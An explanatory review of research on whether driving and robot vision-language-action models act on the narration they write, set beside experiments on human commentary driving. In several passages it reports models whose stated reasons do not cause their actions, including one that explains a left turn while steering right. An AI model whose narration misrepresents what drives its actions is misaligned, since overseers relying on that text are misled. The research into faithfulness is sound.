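# Does requiring live narration change how embodied AI agents act?

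## What it means for a driver or a robot to narrate

Some AI models that drive cars and move robots write about the scene and their next action while they work. Such a driving model takes in camera images, writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and then outputs a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, take the sentence to imply that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a real cause of the slowing. A passenger who reads the sentence will probably assume both, but the model could write it and the car could then slow down without either being true.

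Narration here means any text or speech that an agent produces about the scene, its intentions or its reasons while it is acting. Police and advanced drivers learn to give a running commentary as they drive, often to an instructor in the next seat. Most of the models instead write a short passage before each action. The text serves mainly as input to the model's own next step, so there may be no listener.

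### How a model turns images into actions

Earlier learned driving systems mapped camera images directly to steering and speed without using language, which left engineers with little they could interpret, according to *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A vision-language-action model (VLA) puts a language model between the camera images and the action. An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In the driving model that the chip maker NVIDIA presents in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The navigation instruction and the vehicle's recent speed and position (its ego history) also become tokens. The language model continues this sequence one token at a time, as a chatbot does, and the continuation can include a description of the scene, a reason and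 a decision. The VLA then produces an action, which is usually a series of points to pass through for a car, or a few small gripper movements for a robot arm.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as a product of two probabilities. In words:

p(action, text | observation) = p(action | text, observation) × p(text | observation)

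The last factor is the probability of each text given the scene, and the factor before it is the probability of each action given that text and the same scene. The equation is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every model that outputs both text and actions, including one in which the text has no effect on the action. The action factor is conditioned on both the text and the observation, so if the images and the ego history already determine the path, its value is the same whatever the text is.

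In an invented example, two models receive the same image of a pedestrian. Both write "slow down" nine times in ten and "keep speed" otherwise, and both brake in 86% of runs. Model A brakes with probability 0.95 after "slow down" and 0.05 after "keep speed" (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86). Model B brakes with probability 0.86 after either, so its words have no effect on its braking. Somebody who only watches may well conclude that B mostly does what it writes, because its words and action agree in about 79% of runs, compared with 95% for A. To detect the difference, the observer has to replace "slow down" with "keep speed", leave the images alone and see whether the braking changes. The swap lowers A's braking rate by 90 percentage points and leaves B's unchanged. Researchers make this swap in text edit experiments on real models.

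Ordinary training does little to prevent model B. Developers train these models largely by imitation, to reproduce the path a human driver took. The images and the ego history often predict that path well by themselves, so a sentence that only repeats what the images show will hardly reduce the error. Foutter and colleagues describe a strict design that would rule out model B. In it, the scene leads to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a decision, and the decision alone to the path. But a decision such as "slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't specify where the lane bends, so a path generator with no other information would drive badly. Practical models therefore let the path generator use the images as well.

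### Before the action, beside it, or only in training

How much the text can affect an agent's actions depends on where the designers put it. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the action and can use it when producing that action. AutoVLA, a driving model from 2025, is the clearest example. It has a codebook of short physical movements, each with its own token, so words and movements form a single sequence in which every movement comes after the reasoning.

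Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), a method from 2024, had already brought the same order to robot arms. The arm's model writes a plan, the current sub-task, the next movement and the positions of objects and gripper before it writes the action tokens. DeepThinkVLA, from 2025, keeps that order but writes its reasoning token by token and then produces a block of arm movements all at once. In driving, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimLingo* that a model's answers to questions about a scene help with driving only if they match its actions. Their model can write a commentary first and then produce its path and speed in one step.

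ORION, another driving model from 2025, also belongs in this group, with the reservation that its planner does not receive the language model's answers as text. The language model goes through three rounds of question and answer, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model compresses this exchange into a planning token, which the separate planner uses to draw the path. The words can influence the path through the token, though much of their meaning may be lost in the compression.

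Other designs produce text alongside the action or after it, and the text does not affect the action. LINGO-1, which the London company Wayve released in September 2023, is no longer current, but it remains the closest of these systems to human commentary. According to Wayve's *Robot car talk*, the company trained it on data from its expert drivers "commentating as they drive". LINGO-1 could comment on a scene and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?", but it was an open-loop commentator and did not steer. Wayve promoted it as a way to see into its driving models. Because it took no part in the driving, it could provide that only to the extent that its account happened to match what the driving model computed.

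Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, did drive. Automotive World reported that it combined a Wayve vision model with a language model, and that it predicted a driving path and commented on its decisions. Because the path and the commentary come from one network, they share much of their computation and are likely to agree, but this is a weaker link than if the path depended on the words. In OmniDrive, another driving model, the planning component does not take the reasoning as an input, so editing the text could not change how the car moves. Manalu and colleagues considered OmniDrive for their experiments but left it out for this reason.

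Text can also be used only in training. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions two systems of this type. In VLM-AD, a vision-language model supervises the training, and in DiMA, the developers transfer such a model's knowledge into a smaller planner that contains no language model. A planner like DiMA's writes nothing while driving, so if it drives better than a planner without that training, the improvement comes from what it learned from text. The same may be true of a model that does write while driving, so a fair test of live narration has to separate the effect of producing text from the effect of having been trained on it.

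### The Alpamayo models

Much of the evidence on driving comes from NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, because NVIDIA publishes the weights and outside groups can experiment on them. Each model has two parts. The backbone, a language model that also takes images, writes a short statement of a driving decision and its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." NVIDIA calls this statement a Chain of Causation. A second network, the action expert, generates the vehicle's path.

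The action expert receives the sentence through the backbone's key-value cache rather than as text. This cache contains the intermediate results that each backbone layer stores for every token it processes. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), each layer of the expert draws on the full cache of the matching backbone layer. That cache holds entries for the images, the ego history, the prompt and the sentence. The expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

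The sentence is therefore "not a caption but part of the condition", as *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) puts it. It is one of several parts, and how heavily the expert draws on the image entries depends on its training. Even the entries for the words contain some visual information, because the backbone computed them with the images in its context.

The backbone's text depends on the sentences NVIDIA trained it on. For each video clip, a labeller chooses at most one decision about speed and one about direction from a fixed list, which includes yielding, changing lanes and nudging sideways within the lane. The labeller may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments this way. It says about a tenth need human verification, and it uses large models such as GPT-5 for much of the labelling.

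A Chain of Causation is thus a reconstruction. A person or a model watched the recording and inferred the driver's probable reason, whereas the drivers behind LINGO-1 gave their own reasons. The labellers also see the six seconds after the key moment and take the decision from that footage. This probably strengthens the link between words and path. If a driver could have passed an obstacle on either side, the action expert can't tell from the images which side the driver chose, but it can tell from the training sentence, so using the words helps it predict the path. On the road, the backbone has to choose the side without seeing what happens next, and its sentence may be wrong.

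Alpamayo 1.5 followed the R1 model on 19 March 2026, with 8.2 billion parameters in the backbone and 2.3 billion in the action expert, according to the model card from NVIDIA (2026). The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates the release of its weights to 4 August 2026. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model for the car's own computer, came out in November. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it generates reasoning only when needed, so there may be no narration to study on a routine stretch of road. The following month, NVIDIA (2026) extended the design beyond passenger cars to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles.

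Two groups have compared R1 with 1.5 to learn how reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) affects the link between a model's words and its path, but they disagree about what else changed. Manalu and colleagues write that the models differ only in this last stage of training, because the R1 weights they tested were trained on labelled examples alone and 1.5 added reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. NVIDIA's model card supports the claim about the backbone, since it lists Cosmos-Reason2, while the R1 paper lists Cosmos-Reason. Any difference between the two models could therefore have more than one cause.

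### Useful narration and faithful narration

NVIDIA describes the path from Alpamayo 2 Super as what the vehicle could do next, and the reasoning trace as insight into why. Offering insight into why goes beyond saying that the text helps the model drive. Narration is useful if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects what caused the action. Foutter and colleagues, who call useful narration "functional", treat the two qualities as separate, and a model can score high on one and low on the other.

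If a model drives better when it writes a sentence first, the content of the sentence may be responsible. But the extra tokens also give the model more computation before it commits to a path, and learning to write explanations may have taught the backbone to notice pedestrians. If either of these accounts for the improvement, the model could give the wrong reason and brake just as well, and the narration would be useful without being faithful to why the model braked.

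In the reverse case, a model writes "stop for the animal in the road" when the road is empty, and stops because of the sentence. Its narration is faithful but makes the driving worse. Nguyen and colleagues saw something close to this when they ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the driving simulator CARLA, whose images look unlike the model's training data. On a suburban route with no traffic, the model got stuck in all four trials while describing speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When they replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

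Whether a sentence accurately describes the scene is also separate from whether it affects the action. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's traces match what is in front of the car. A false sentence can still cause an action, as the imaginary animals suggest, and a true one can have no effect. For example, the text may correctly mention a pedestrian when the car is slowing because the vehicle ahead has slowed.

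Consistency between text and action is the easiest thing to check from outside. Foutter and colleagues show that if a model were faithful in their strict sense, a perfect judge would find every step consistent with the one before, from scene to description to decision to path. An inconsistency is therefore evidence against a model's faithfulness. Consistency does not establish faithfulness, however, because a model can compute its path without relying on the text and still produce text that is consistent at every step.

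### How researchers score a path

In an open-loop test the model receives a recorded scene and predicts a path, and the researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. The model's output never moves anything. The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on the two paths:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted point − recorded point‖, summed over T points

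Suppose the recorded driver braked for the pedestrian and had travelled 4, 7 and 9 metres after one, two and three seconds. The model predicts a steady speed, with distances of 5, 10 and 15 metres. The gaps are 1, 3 and 6 metres, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 10/3, or about 3.3 metres. The final displacement error is the last gap, 6 metres.

Many papers report minADE instead, which gives the model several attempts and counts only the best. If a second attempt gives 4, 7 and 10 metres, its gaps are 0, 0 and 1, and the minADE for the pair is about 0.33 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* uses six attempts. A model that brakes in one of the six and drives on in the other five can still get an excellent minADE, so an excellent score means that at least one candidate path was good, but the car might not have taken it.

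Manalu and colleagues use the ADE formula differently, to measure the distance between two paths from the same model, one produced with its original text and one with edited text. A large value means that the edit changed the path a lot. It doesn't measure whether the change improved the path.

In a closed-loop test, the model's path moves the car, real or simulated, and the next images depend on where the car went. Small errors can accumulate, and so can the effects of narration, because a sentence that slows the car changes what the cameras show a second later, and with it the next sentence. For robot arms, the typical closed-loop score is the share of tasks the arm completes. For cars, researchers count failures. *Alpamayo-R1* reports how often the vehicle leaves the road or comes too close to another road user in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. These run in AlpaSim, a simulator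 that rebuilds recorded streets and renders new views when the car departs from the original route. The paper acknowledges that good open-loop scores do not reliably carry over to such tests. The simulation is also limited because the other cars and the pedestrians replay their recorded movements, so a pedestrian who would have stepped back from a car that failed to slow down keeps walking.

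## Experiments with human drivers who speak while driving

Police have long believed that speaking a commentary helps drivers notice hazards, as Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010) note in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*. The experiments suggest that people drive worse while giving a commentary, but that training in it makes them drive better later, when they are silent, although this benefit may be brief. Some driving models also keep the benefit of training on text when they run without writing any.

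Most of the experiments use a hazard perception test. The participant watches film shot from the driver's seat and presses a button whenever something may force the driver to brake or swerve. The researchers measure the share of hazards the participant responds to and the delay before each press. They use film because exposing people to real hazards raises ethical problems, as *How Can On-Road Hazard Perception and Anticipation Be Improved* points out.

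Scores on hazard perception tests are related to crash risk. In Queensland, candidates who fail must drive under restrictions for another year. During that year, their crash risk is 25% higher than that of candidates who passed, according to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. Austroads' *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (2025) explains that licensing systems adopted the tests because skills such as visual search and hazard perception are critical to safe driving. The correlation between scores and crash risk doesn't establish that a course that raises scores will also prevent crashes.

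### Commentary training and later silent driving

Isler, Starkey and Williamson worked with 24 New Zealand drivers aged 18 or 19 in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* (2009). Eight watched 12 traffic clips containing about 150 hazards and talked through the hazards they saw. Eight more watched the same clips without speaking, and the last eight watched muted television commercials. Everyone took a demanding version of the hazard perception test before and after. They clicked a mouse at each hazard and then named it, so the test was not entirely silent. They also had to use the mouse to keep a drifting dot inside a small square, as a substitute for steering.

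The two control groups had similar scores, so the researchers pooled them. Before training, the eight trainees found 73.1% of the hazards and the 16 controls found 76.3%. Afterwards, the trainees found 77.2% and the controls 62.5%, a gap of about three hazards out of 23. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that group membership accounts for once other factors are set aside, was 0.33. By convention, 0.14 is a large effect. The trainees also responded sooner than the controls, after 6.83 seconds compared with 7.65, and made no more tracking errors.

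Most of the gap opened because the controls got worse. The clips in the second test were probably harder, since a group of eight experienced drivers, who also trained, fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. Isler and colleagues interpret the fall this way because they assume commentary training could not have harmed experienced drivers, but they had no untrained experienced drivers to test that assumption. The decline among the untrained young drivers does support their interpretation. The response times are less reliable because the paper gives the trainees' average as 6.83 seconds in one passage and 7.66 in another. The second figure is almost identical to the control group's, so it may be a copying error.

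Crundall and colleagues used a driving simulator, so their participants had to control a car as well as spot hazards. Learner drivers first drove a virtual route containing nine hazards, and one group then trained in commentary driving. In a later drive, the trained learners had fewer crashes than a control group, and they slowed down and braked earlier as they approached hazards. The benefit was larger for some types of hazard than for others. These results matter more than faster button presses because slowing down can prevent a collision.

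Later studies found similar results. In Cantwell, Isler and Starkey (2013), *The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour*, ten learner drivers heard an example of expert commentary and then practised their own on 12 clips. Afterwards they found 84.9% of the hazards, compared with 63.9% for ten learners who had only watched the clips (partial eta squared 0.42). The trained learners also fixated on more separate regions of the scene, mostly places where hazards tend to appear, such as rows of parked cars.

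Cantwell (2021), in *The Role of Hazard Perception in Speed Choice*, reports a similar improvement among 40 drivers. The novices have the same average age as the 2013 sample, 16.6 years, so the two studies may share participants. In another experiment with 22 drivers, those who had given a commentary also chose slower speeds than the controls when asked what speed they considered appropriate. *Hazard Perception in Older Drivers With Eye Disease* cites a programme for older drivers that combined their own commentary with an expert's and cut response times by 0.81 seconds.

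The video studies with young drivers share a weakness, because the trainees searched for hazards while the controls only watched. Isler's controls gained no more from watching traffic than from watching commercials, which suggests that passive viewing helps very little. The trainees may therefore have gained from searching actively, whether or not they put what they saw into words.

Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, dealt with this by giving the controls a task. All 46 participants watched a 30-minute film of a drive and pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard. Half heard an experienced driver's commentary and half watched the film muted. Everyone then took a hazard perception test in three blocks of ten hazards. Half of each group spoke a commentary during the first two blocks while the rest stayed silent, and nobody spoke during the third. Participants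 were 20 years old on average and had got their licences an average of two and a half years earlier.

Among the participants who never spoke, those who had heard the expert found more hazards than the others in the first block, but did not find them faster. This advantage was absent in the second and third blocks. Half an hour of expert commentary therefore had a measurable benefit for one block, or about seven minutes of film. The benefit may have faded, or the other group may have caught up through practice. For choosing a training method, the explanation matters little, because looking for hazards in silence did as well as listening to an expert.

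This null result can't rule out a modest lasting benefit. Young and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, because earlier studies had reported even larger ones, including Isler's, which they calculate as 1.04. They calculated an 83% chance of detecting an effect that size, but the chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5 would have been only about one in two. The difference they observed in the third block was 0.06.

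Isler and colleagues cite some evidence of longer-lasting change from a 2002 study by Chapman, Underwood and Roberts, in which training altered young drivers' eye movements. Some of the changes were still measurable in the laboratory three to six months later. The course combined commentary with training in anticipation and visual search, so the commentary may not have caused the changes.

Practising commentary did not help either. In the third block, participants who had spent two blocks talking were neither faster nor more accurate than those who had stayed silent. Young and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had to press a key for hazards while they practised, which may have limited what they learned from speaking.

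### Speaking while hazards develop

In most of these training studies, participants were silent or nearly silent when researchers measured their responses, whereas advanced drivers speak while driving. *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) reports two experiments in which people spoke during the test. In the first, participants who gave a live commentary took significantly longer to respond to hazards than an untrained, silent control group. Unlike the controls, the speakers had also heard an example of expert commentary. Other studies had found that hearing an expert helps, so speaking was the more likely cause of the delay.

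In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the drivers were slow because they had too much to say. They compared a short, clipped commentary with a full one and with silence. Both kinds of commentary lowered accuracy and lengthened response times compared with silence, and there was no difference between them.

The 2017 experiment separated hearing an expert from speaking. Each row of the table compares participants who had heard the expert with participants who had watched the muted film.

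| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3, everyone silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent throughout | Those who heard the expert found more hazards, at the same speed | No difference | No difference |
| Spoke in blocks 1 and 2 | Those who heard the expert found fewer hazards and were slower | Those who heard the expert found fewer hazards and were slower | No difference |

Hearing the expert helped participants who then kept quiet but hurt those who spoke. The trained speakers took about 400 milliseconds longer to respond, and a car at 50 km/h covers about five and a half metres in that time. They did not improve in the second block, so unfamiliarity with the task was not the only problem, although police drivers get far more practice than two blocks.

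The 400-millisecond delay probably includes some hazards that participants missed. When somebody failed to respond, the researchers entered the longest response time that would still have counted as correct. This keeps people who miss the difficult hazards from looking fast, but it also means that misses raise the average delay. Slow responses can also lower accuracy, because a press after the time limit counts as a miss. The accuracy and speed results are therefore not independent.

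Young and colleagues conclude that speaking did no harm to the participants who had not heard the expert. They had given this group only a short instruction to say what they could see, what might happen and what they would do. Their conclusion fits a 1997 experiment in which Crundall and Underwood asked people to say what they were looking at during a hazard test and found no change in their responses or eye movements. But Young and colleagues' conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the follow-up tests in the 2017 paper compare speakers who had heard the expert with speakers who had not. The paper reports no direct test of the untrained speakers against their silent counterparts, so untrained commentary may have slightly harmed performance.

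### Why commentary slows the response

One explanation is that speaking and spotting hazards compete for attention. People have a limited capacity for conscious thought, and when two tasks need it at the same moment, one is delayed. If a pedestrian steps out while the driver is still working out what to say about a parked van, the driver responds late. Isler and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenna and Farrand in which drivers had to produce random letters during a hazard test. Experienced drivers then performed well below the normal level of novices, so spotting hazards evidently still takes effort after years of driving.

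The delay could instead come from the time it takes to form and pronounce words. The clipped commentary is evidence against this, because saying fewer words should have reduced the delay. Drivers may take just as long to decide what to mention even when they say it briefly, but that explanation is closer to competition for attention than to slow speech.

Speaking also changes how people look at the road. In both the 2014 and 2017 papers, speakers made shorter fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one point. In the second block of the 2017 experiment, the first look at a hazard lasted about 330 to 360 milliseconds in the speaking groups and 410 to 430 in the silent ones. Young and colleagues attribute the shorter fixations to the effort of speaking, because they appeared in all speakers, whether or not they had heard the expert, and disappeared once the speakers stopped talking.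 Shorter fixations could otherwise have been a sign of better searching, since experienced drivers also make shorter fixations than novices.

Shorter fixations don't explain the slow responses, because only the speakers who had heard the expert responded more slowly than the rest. In 2014, speakers looked at the hazard as early as silent participants did, and in 2017 they looked at it as often and for as long in total. The drivers apparently saw the hazard but acted on it late. But in the second block of the 2017 experiment, the speakers did look at the hazard later than the others, and in the third block, when they were silent, they looked earlier. Young and colleagues suggest fatigue but say they can't easily explain this result.

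Drivers may also differ in how dangerous something has to look before they call it a hazard. For example, if two drivers both rate the danger in a scene as rising by one point a second, and one presses the button at four points and the other at six, the first responds two seconds faster without seeing anything sooner. Isler and colleagues cite a study by Wallis and Horswill that found something similar. Drivers who had received commentary training responded more readily but were no better at telling dangerous scenes from harmless ones.

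A lower threshold could account for much of the benefit of training, and it might still be useful if it makes people brake earlier. It can't explain the harm from live commentary, because it would make speakers respond sooner. To explain the harm, speaking would have to raise the threshold, perhaps because drivers who have just mentioned a hazard feel they have already responded to it. This is only a possibility, because the 2017 experiment did not measure thresholds.

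Competition for attention fits the results best, and Young and colleagues suspect that making predictions in particular takes up attention. An expert's commentary is full of guesses about what other road users will do next, and participants who imitate it have to produce such guesses continuously. The untrained speakers may have mostly described what was in front of them. But the researchers had asked them for predictions too, so this explanation holds only if they largely ignored that part of their instructions. Nobody analysed recordings of what the two groups said to check this.

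This kind of interference depends on doing two things at once. A driver has to keep watching the road while talking, whereas most vision-language-action models finish the text before producing the action. Their text can still delay the action or lead to the wrong one, but the 400 milliseconds measured in people can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

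Psychologists often ask people to talk while they solve problems and use the speech as evidence of how they think. If talking changed the thinking, this would be poor evidence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that the effect depends on what the speaker has to do to produce the words. They distinguish three levels:

- At Level 1 the thought is already in verbal form and the person only has to voice it.
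- At Level 2 the person has to put something non-verbal, such as a mental image, into words.
- At Level 3 the person has to select certain thoughts, or infer or explain something that they would not otherwise have attended to.

According to their model, speech at Levels 1 and 2 may slow thought slightly but doesn't change its course. Level 3 speech can change it, because the instruction directs attention to new information. They give commentary driving as a typical Level 3 task, since a driver who has to report every hazard must keep checking whether each thing they notice is a hazard.

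Thinking aloud is more fragmentary than a commentary. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe people who multiply 24 by 36 in their heads and say things like "carry the 2" and "let's see". The speakers rarely finish a sentence or correct a mistake. People who explain their thinking to someone else have to put it into connected sentences and check that the explanation makes sense. This pushes them towards more orderly strategies, and Ericsson and Simon report that it changes performance, mostly for the better. They cite a study in which students who had to explain material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a control group.

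Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the distinction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining improved performance compared with silence. People tended to take longer with all forms of verbal reporting. Thinking aloud could still harm performance in some tasks, most likely those where time is short.

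The apparent conflict with the driving experiments, in which a Level 3 task made people worse, can be explained by the time available. A student who explains a physics problem can take an extra minute and end up with a better answer, but in a hazard perception test the scene moves on while the driver is talking, so responding late is itself a failure. Explaining might still improve the driver's understanding of traffic, which could be why commentary helps as training but hurts during the test.

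Each sentence that the Alpamayo models write gives a reason for a decision, which makes it closer to an explanation than to thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's classification.

Ericsson and Simon's work also bears on whether a driver's own account is faithful. Once practice makes an action automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, from which people report. A person asked to explain such an action has to infer the reason. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who looked back on their own behaviour identified its causes no more accurately than observers did. The expert drivers who recorded commentary for Wayve's LINGO-1 spoke during the drive, so they had little time to forget, but they may still have supplied plausible reasons for things they did out of habit.

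### On real roads

Drivers on a real road can protect themselves by talking less. In *Think Aloud Protocol Applied in Naturalistic Driving for Driving Rules Generation* (2020), a driver trained in the method and then spoke while driving, wearing glasses with a camera. When too much was happening at once, the driver often left actions out of the narration. The researchers added them to the transcript from the video, and sometimes had to guess what the driver had intended. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts such gaps, because the main task can interrupt putting thoughts into words. An instructor in the next seat should therefore not assume that silence means nothing is happening, since the driver may say less at the busiest moments.

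Young and colleagues accept that drivers on the road might compensate by slowing down and putting driving before talking. Their participants had less freedom to do this, because none of them could slow the film down and at least the untrained speakers were told to talk continuously. If drivers on the road do compensate, the video tests overstate the harm.

Speaking could interfere more with real driving than with watching a film, because a driver also has to control the car. Mackenzie and Harris, in *Eye movements and hazard perception in active and passive driving*, found that people scanned the road less in a driving simulator than in a comparable video test, and looked closer to the front of the car. Drivers who are already searching less widely may have less attention to spare for a commentary. None of these experiments compared speaking with silence on a real road while measuring responses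 to hazards, so the net effect there is unknown.

Isler and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mills and colleagues in which commentary training during real driving shortened response times in hazard tests. The best evidence of how training affects everyday driving comes from Horswill, Hill and colleagues, in *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*. Their six-week course combined several training methods with over a hundred clips of real crashes, so its effects can't be attributed to commentary.

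The evidence on crashes is even weaker. The crashes in Crundall's study happened in a simulator, and none of the commentary experiments tracked participants' accident records. The groups were also small. Isler had eight trainees, and the 2017 experiment had nine trained speakers, its key group, left in the analysis of accuracy and speed after exclusions. Many of the participants were students or teenagers with little driving experience. Experienced police drivers might find live commentary much easier, but learners could find it harder. Young and colleagues cite a 1994 study that found practising it may overload very new drivers.

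Young and colleagues advise against giving a commentary on the road without expert supervision. They note that New Zealand's full licence test required candidates to give one, which encouraged novices to practise. They also mention police drivers who must keep the control room informed of the risks when alone in the car during a pursuit. These drivers speak for a listener and cannot simply stop when the road gets busy. Young and colleagues call for careful research because commentary slowed people's responses even when they had no car to control.

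## Models trained and run with and without narration

A driver trained to give commentary can also drive silently, so researchers can measure the effect of the training separately from the effect of speaking. They can do the same with models by training one on actions alone and another on actions and text. If the second model does better than the first even when it writes nothing, the training helped. If it does better still when it writes before acting, the writing helped too.

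Many published comparisons instead use one model that both learned from text and writes text, and another that does neither, so they measure the two effects together.

### Alpamayo-R1 with and without its sentences

NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1 measure both effects together. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA further trained three versions of a base model that could already predict paths, using the same clips for each. One version learned only the path, another learned to write short labels for speed and steering before the path, and the third learned to write a full Chain of Causation sentence. The table gives each version's minADE over six seconds in metres, where lower is better.

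| Test scenes and model size | Path only | Labels, then path | Sentence, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, no route given, 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary, route given, 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult, route given, 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The version that writes sentences has the lowest error in every row. Its error is 13% (about 13 centimetres) lower than the path-only version's on the difficult scenes, 5% (4 centimetres) lower on ordinary scenes with a route, and less than 2% lower for the small model without a route. NVIDIA gives no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

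On the difficult scenes, the labels alone account for about half of the gain, so a model gets much of the benefit from learning to name its manoeuvre, without explaining why it chose it. In the small model without a route, however, the labels slightly increased the error.

minADE counts only the best of the six attempts, so it may also favour the models that write. A model that writes "yield" in one attempt and "proceed" in another will probably produce more varied paths, which can improve the best path without improving the typical one. NVIDIA reports the error of the single most likely path for a small model that writes sentences (2.12 metres before reinforcement learning), but not for the path-only version.

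The closed-loop test doesn't have this problem, because the simulated car has to follow one path. In the 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios, the path-only car left the road in 17% of cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 11%. Close encounters with other road users were about equally common, at 4% and 3%. The average distance between incidents of either type rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but the score that counts only close encounters the car was responsible for rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

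NVIDIA's results table gives off-road rates of 17 ± 3 and 11 ± 2 without defining the ranges. If the ranges are standard errors, the 6-point difference is about 1.7 times its own standard error of 3.6 (the square root of 3² + 2²), a little short of the usual threshold of about 2. If they are standard deviations over repeated runs, the averages are more precise than the ranges suggest. Either way, the result depends on only about 13 departures from the road compared with about 8. The close-encounter rates, 4 ± 3 and 3 ± 2, are indistinguishable.

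Two rules of the simulation affect these numbers. A run ends at the first incident, so a car that leaves the road early cannot come too close to anyone later. This may slightly understate the path-only car's close-encounter rate. NVIDIA also excludes incidents when the car is more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the rendered images become unreliable there.

Alpamayo-R1 therefore probably stays on the road more often than a model without text, but there is no good evidence that it avoids other road users better. The test doesn't show whether Alpamayo would have done just as well if it had been trained with text but run without generating any.

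### Driving models that gain nothing from text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found no benefit from narration. They built a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for each, given the true positions of surrounding objects and the path the human driver went on to take. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on different parts of the data and tested them on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types.

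The version that learned and wrote reasoning had a closed-loop score of 92.4 over three seconds, and a version that only planned scored 92.6. Another version, with neither reasoning nor images, scored 92.5 using only a text description of the car's own speed, recent positions and navigation goal. Song and colleagues call this information the textual priors. When they removed it but kept the images and reasoning, the score fell to 79.2 and the average displacement error rose from 0.33 to 2.26 metres. The reasoning version collided slightly less often (2.15% of cases) than the planning-only version (2.55%), but the version without reasoning or images was in between (2.45%).

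Like NVIDIA's tests, this comparison removes both training on text and writing at run time, so it can't separate their effects. That matters less here because the total effect was about zero, unless one helped as much as the other hurt.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the models plan from the priors. When they replaced the driving decision in a finished model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Contradictory images had equally little effect. But in a version with further reinforcement learning, they added a false sideways speed to the priors, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. This moved the end of the path by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. They also mirrored the recorded positions so that a car drifting left appeared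 to have drifted right. In every case they inspected, the model's text still gave correct reasons for a left turn, but the path went right.

They also measured this model's attention, the weights that set how much a language model draws on each earlier token. While it planned, 27% of the attention in the last layer went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. Attention is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a model can attend to a token without the token's content changing the output. The 19% therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning mattered a good deal.

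The blind model's score is a reason not to generalise from this result. A car that can't see a red light should fail any test that requires stopping at one, so the three-second test evidently rarely requires it. If seeing the road doesn't improve the score, reasoning about the road can hardly improve it either. NVIDIA's figures support this. On ordinary scenes with a route, the advantage of writing sentences is 4 centimetres over six seconds but only 8 millimetres over three. A car's current speed largely determines where it will be in three seconds, and a decision to yield takes longer to show.

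The main comparison also omits a version with neither the priors nor the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model that has to rely on its cameras.

SimLingo provides a harder test because it has to complete routes in the CARLA simulator with hazards such as jaywalkers and construction sites. Renz and colleagues removed its language tasks from training one by one. Two versions trained on language tasks, but not on instructions paired with matching paths, had driving scores of 84.4 and 84.6, and a version with no language training scored 84.7. The full model, which also learned from the paired instructions, scored 85.1. The team trained each version three times, and the spread between runs was up to 1.5 points, so the language training had no detectable effect on the scores.

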